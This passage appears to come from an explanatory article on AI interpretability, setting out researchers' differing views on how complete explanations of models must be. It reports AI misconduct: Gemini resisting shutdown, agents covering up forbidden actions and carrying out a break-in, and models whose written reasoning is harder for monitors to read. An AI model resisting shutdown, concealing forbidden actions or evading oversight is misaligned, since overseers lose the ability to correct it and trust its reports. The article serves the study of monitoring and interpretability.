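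One of Lindsey's reasons is that reading a model's written reasoning may become less effective. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another is that incidents are growing in number, including cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted to explain them. Lindsey also wants to predict how training will affect the alignment of future models.

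These are good reasons to look inside models, but they don't require a complete explanation. They also complicate the pragmatic advice of 2025, which recommended reading a model's written reasoning early on. The Google team explained Gemini's resistance to shutdown this way, which would have been harder if Gemini's confusion hadn't appeared in its written reasoning.

Henry thinks the investigators of the Hugging Face incident needed to look inside a model and, as far as the public reports indicate, never did. They worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. Neither METR's 91-page report nor OpenAI's 51-page one mentions activations or interpretability. However, OpenAI says its current monitor of written reasoning, which was not running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. If so, OpenAI could have caught the agents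 without examining their activations. METR also could not query the main model involved, so even a perfect interpretability method would not have helped it without access to the model or saved activations.

How complete an explanation has to be depends on the claim it must support. A detector for harmful requests can work well without anyone understanding how the model processes them. To establish that a model has no hidden motive, researchers would need to explain every part that could contain one, or prove a limit on what the unexplained parts can do. Nanda thinks the hope of certifying that a model is free of deception is too narrow a reason to do interpretability. Potts would rely on large-scale adversarial testing for now and invest in interpretability to prepare for when those tests begin to fail.

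Gao is also preparing for that time, so the disagreement is largely about how long researchers have. In 2025, Google DeepMind's team gave particular weight to the possibility that AI would match people at most tasks within two to five years. That would leave little time for a programme whose goal is still an interpretable GPT-1.
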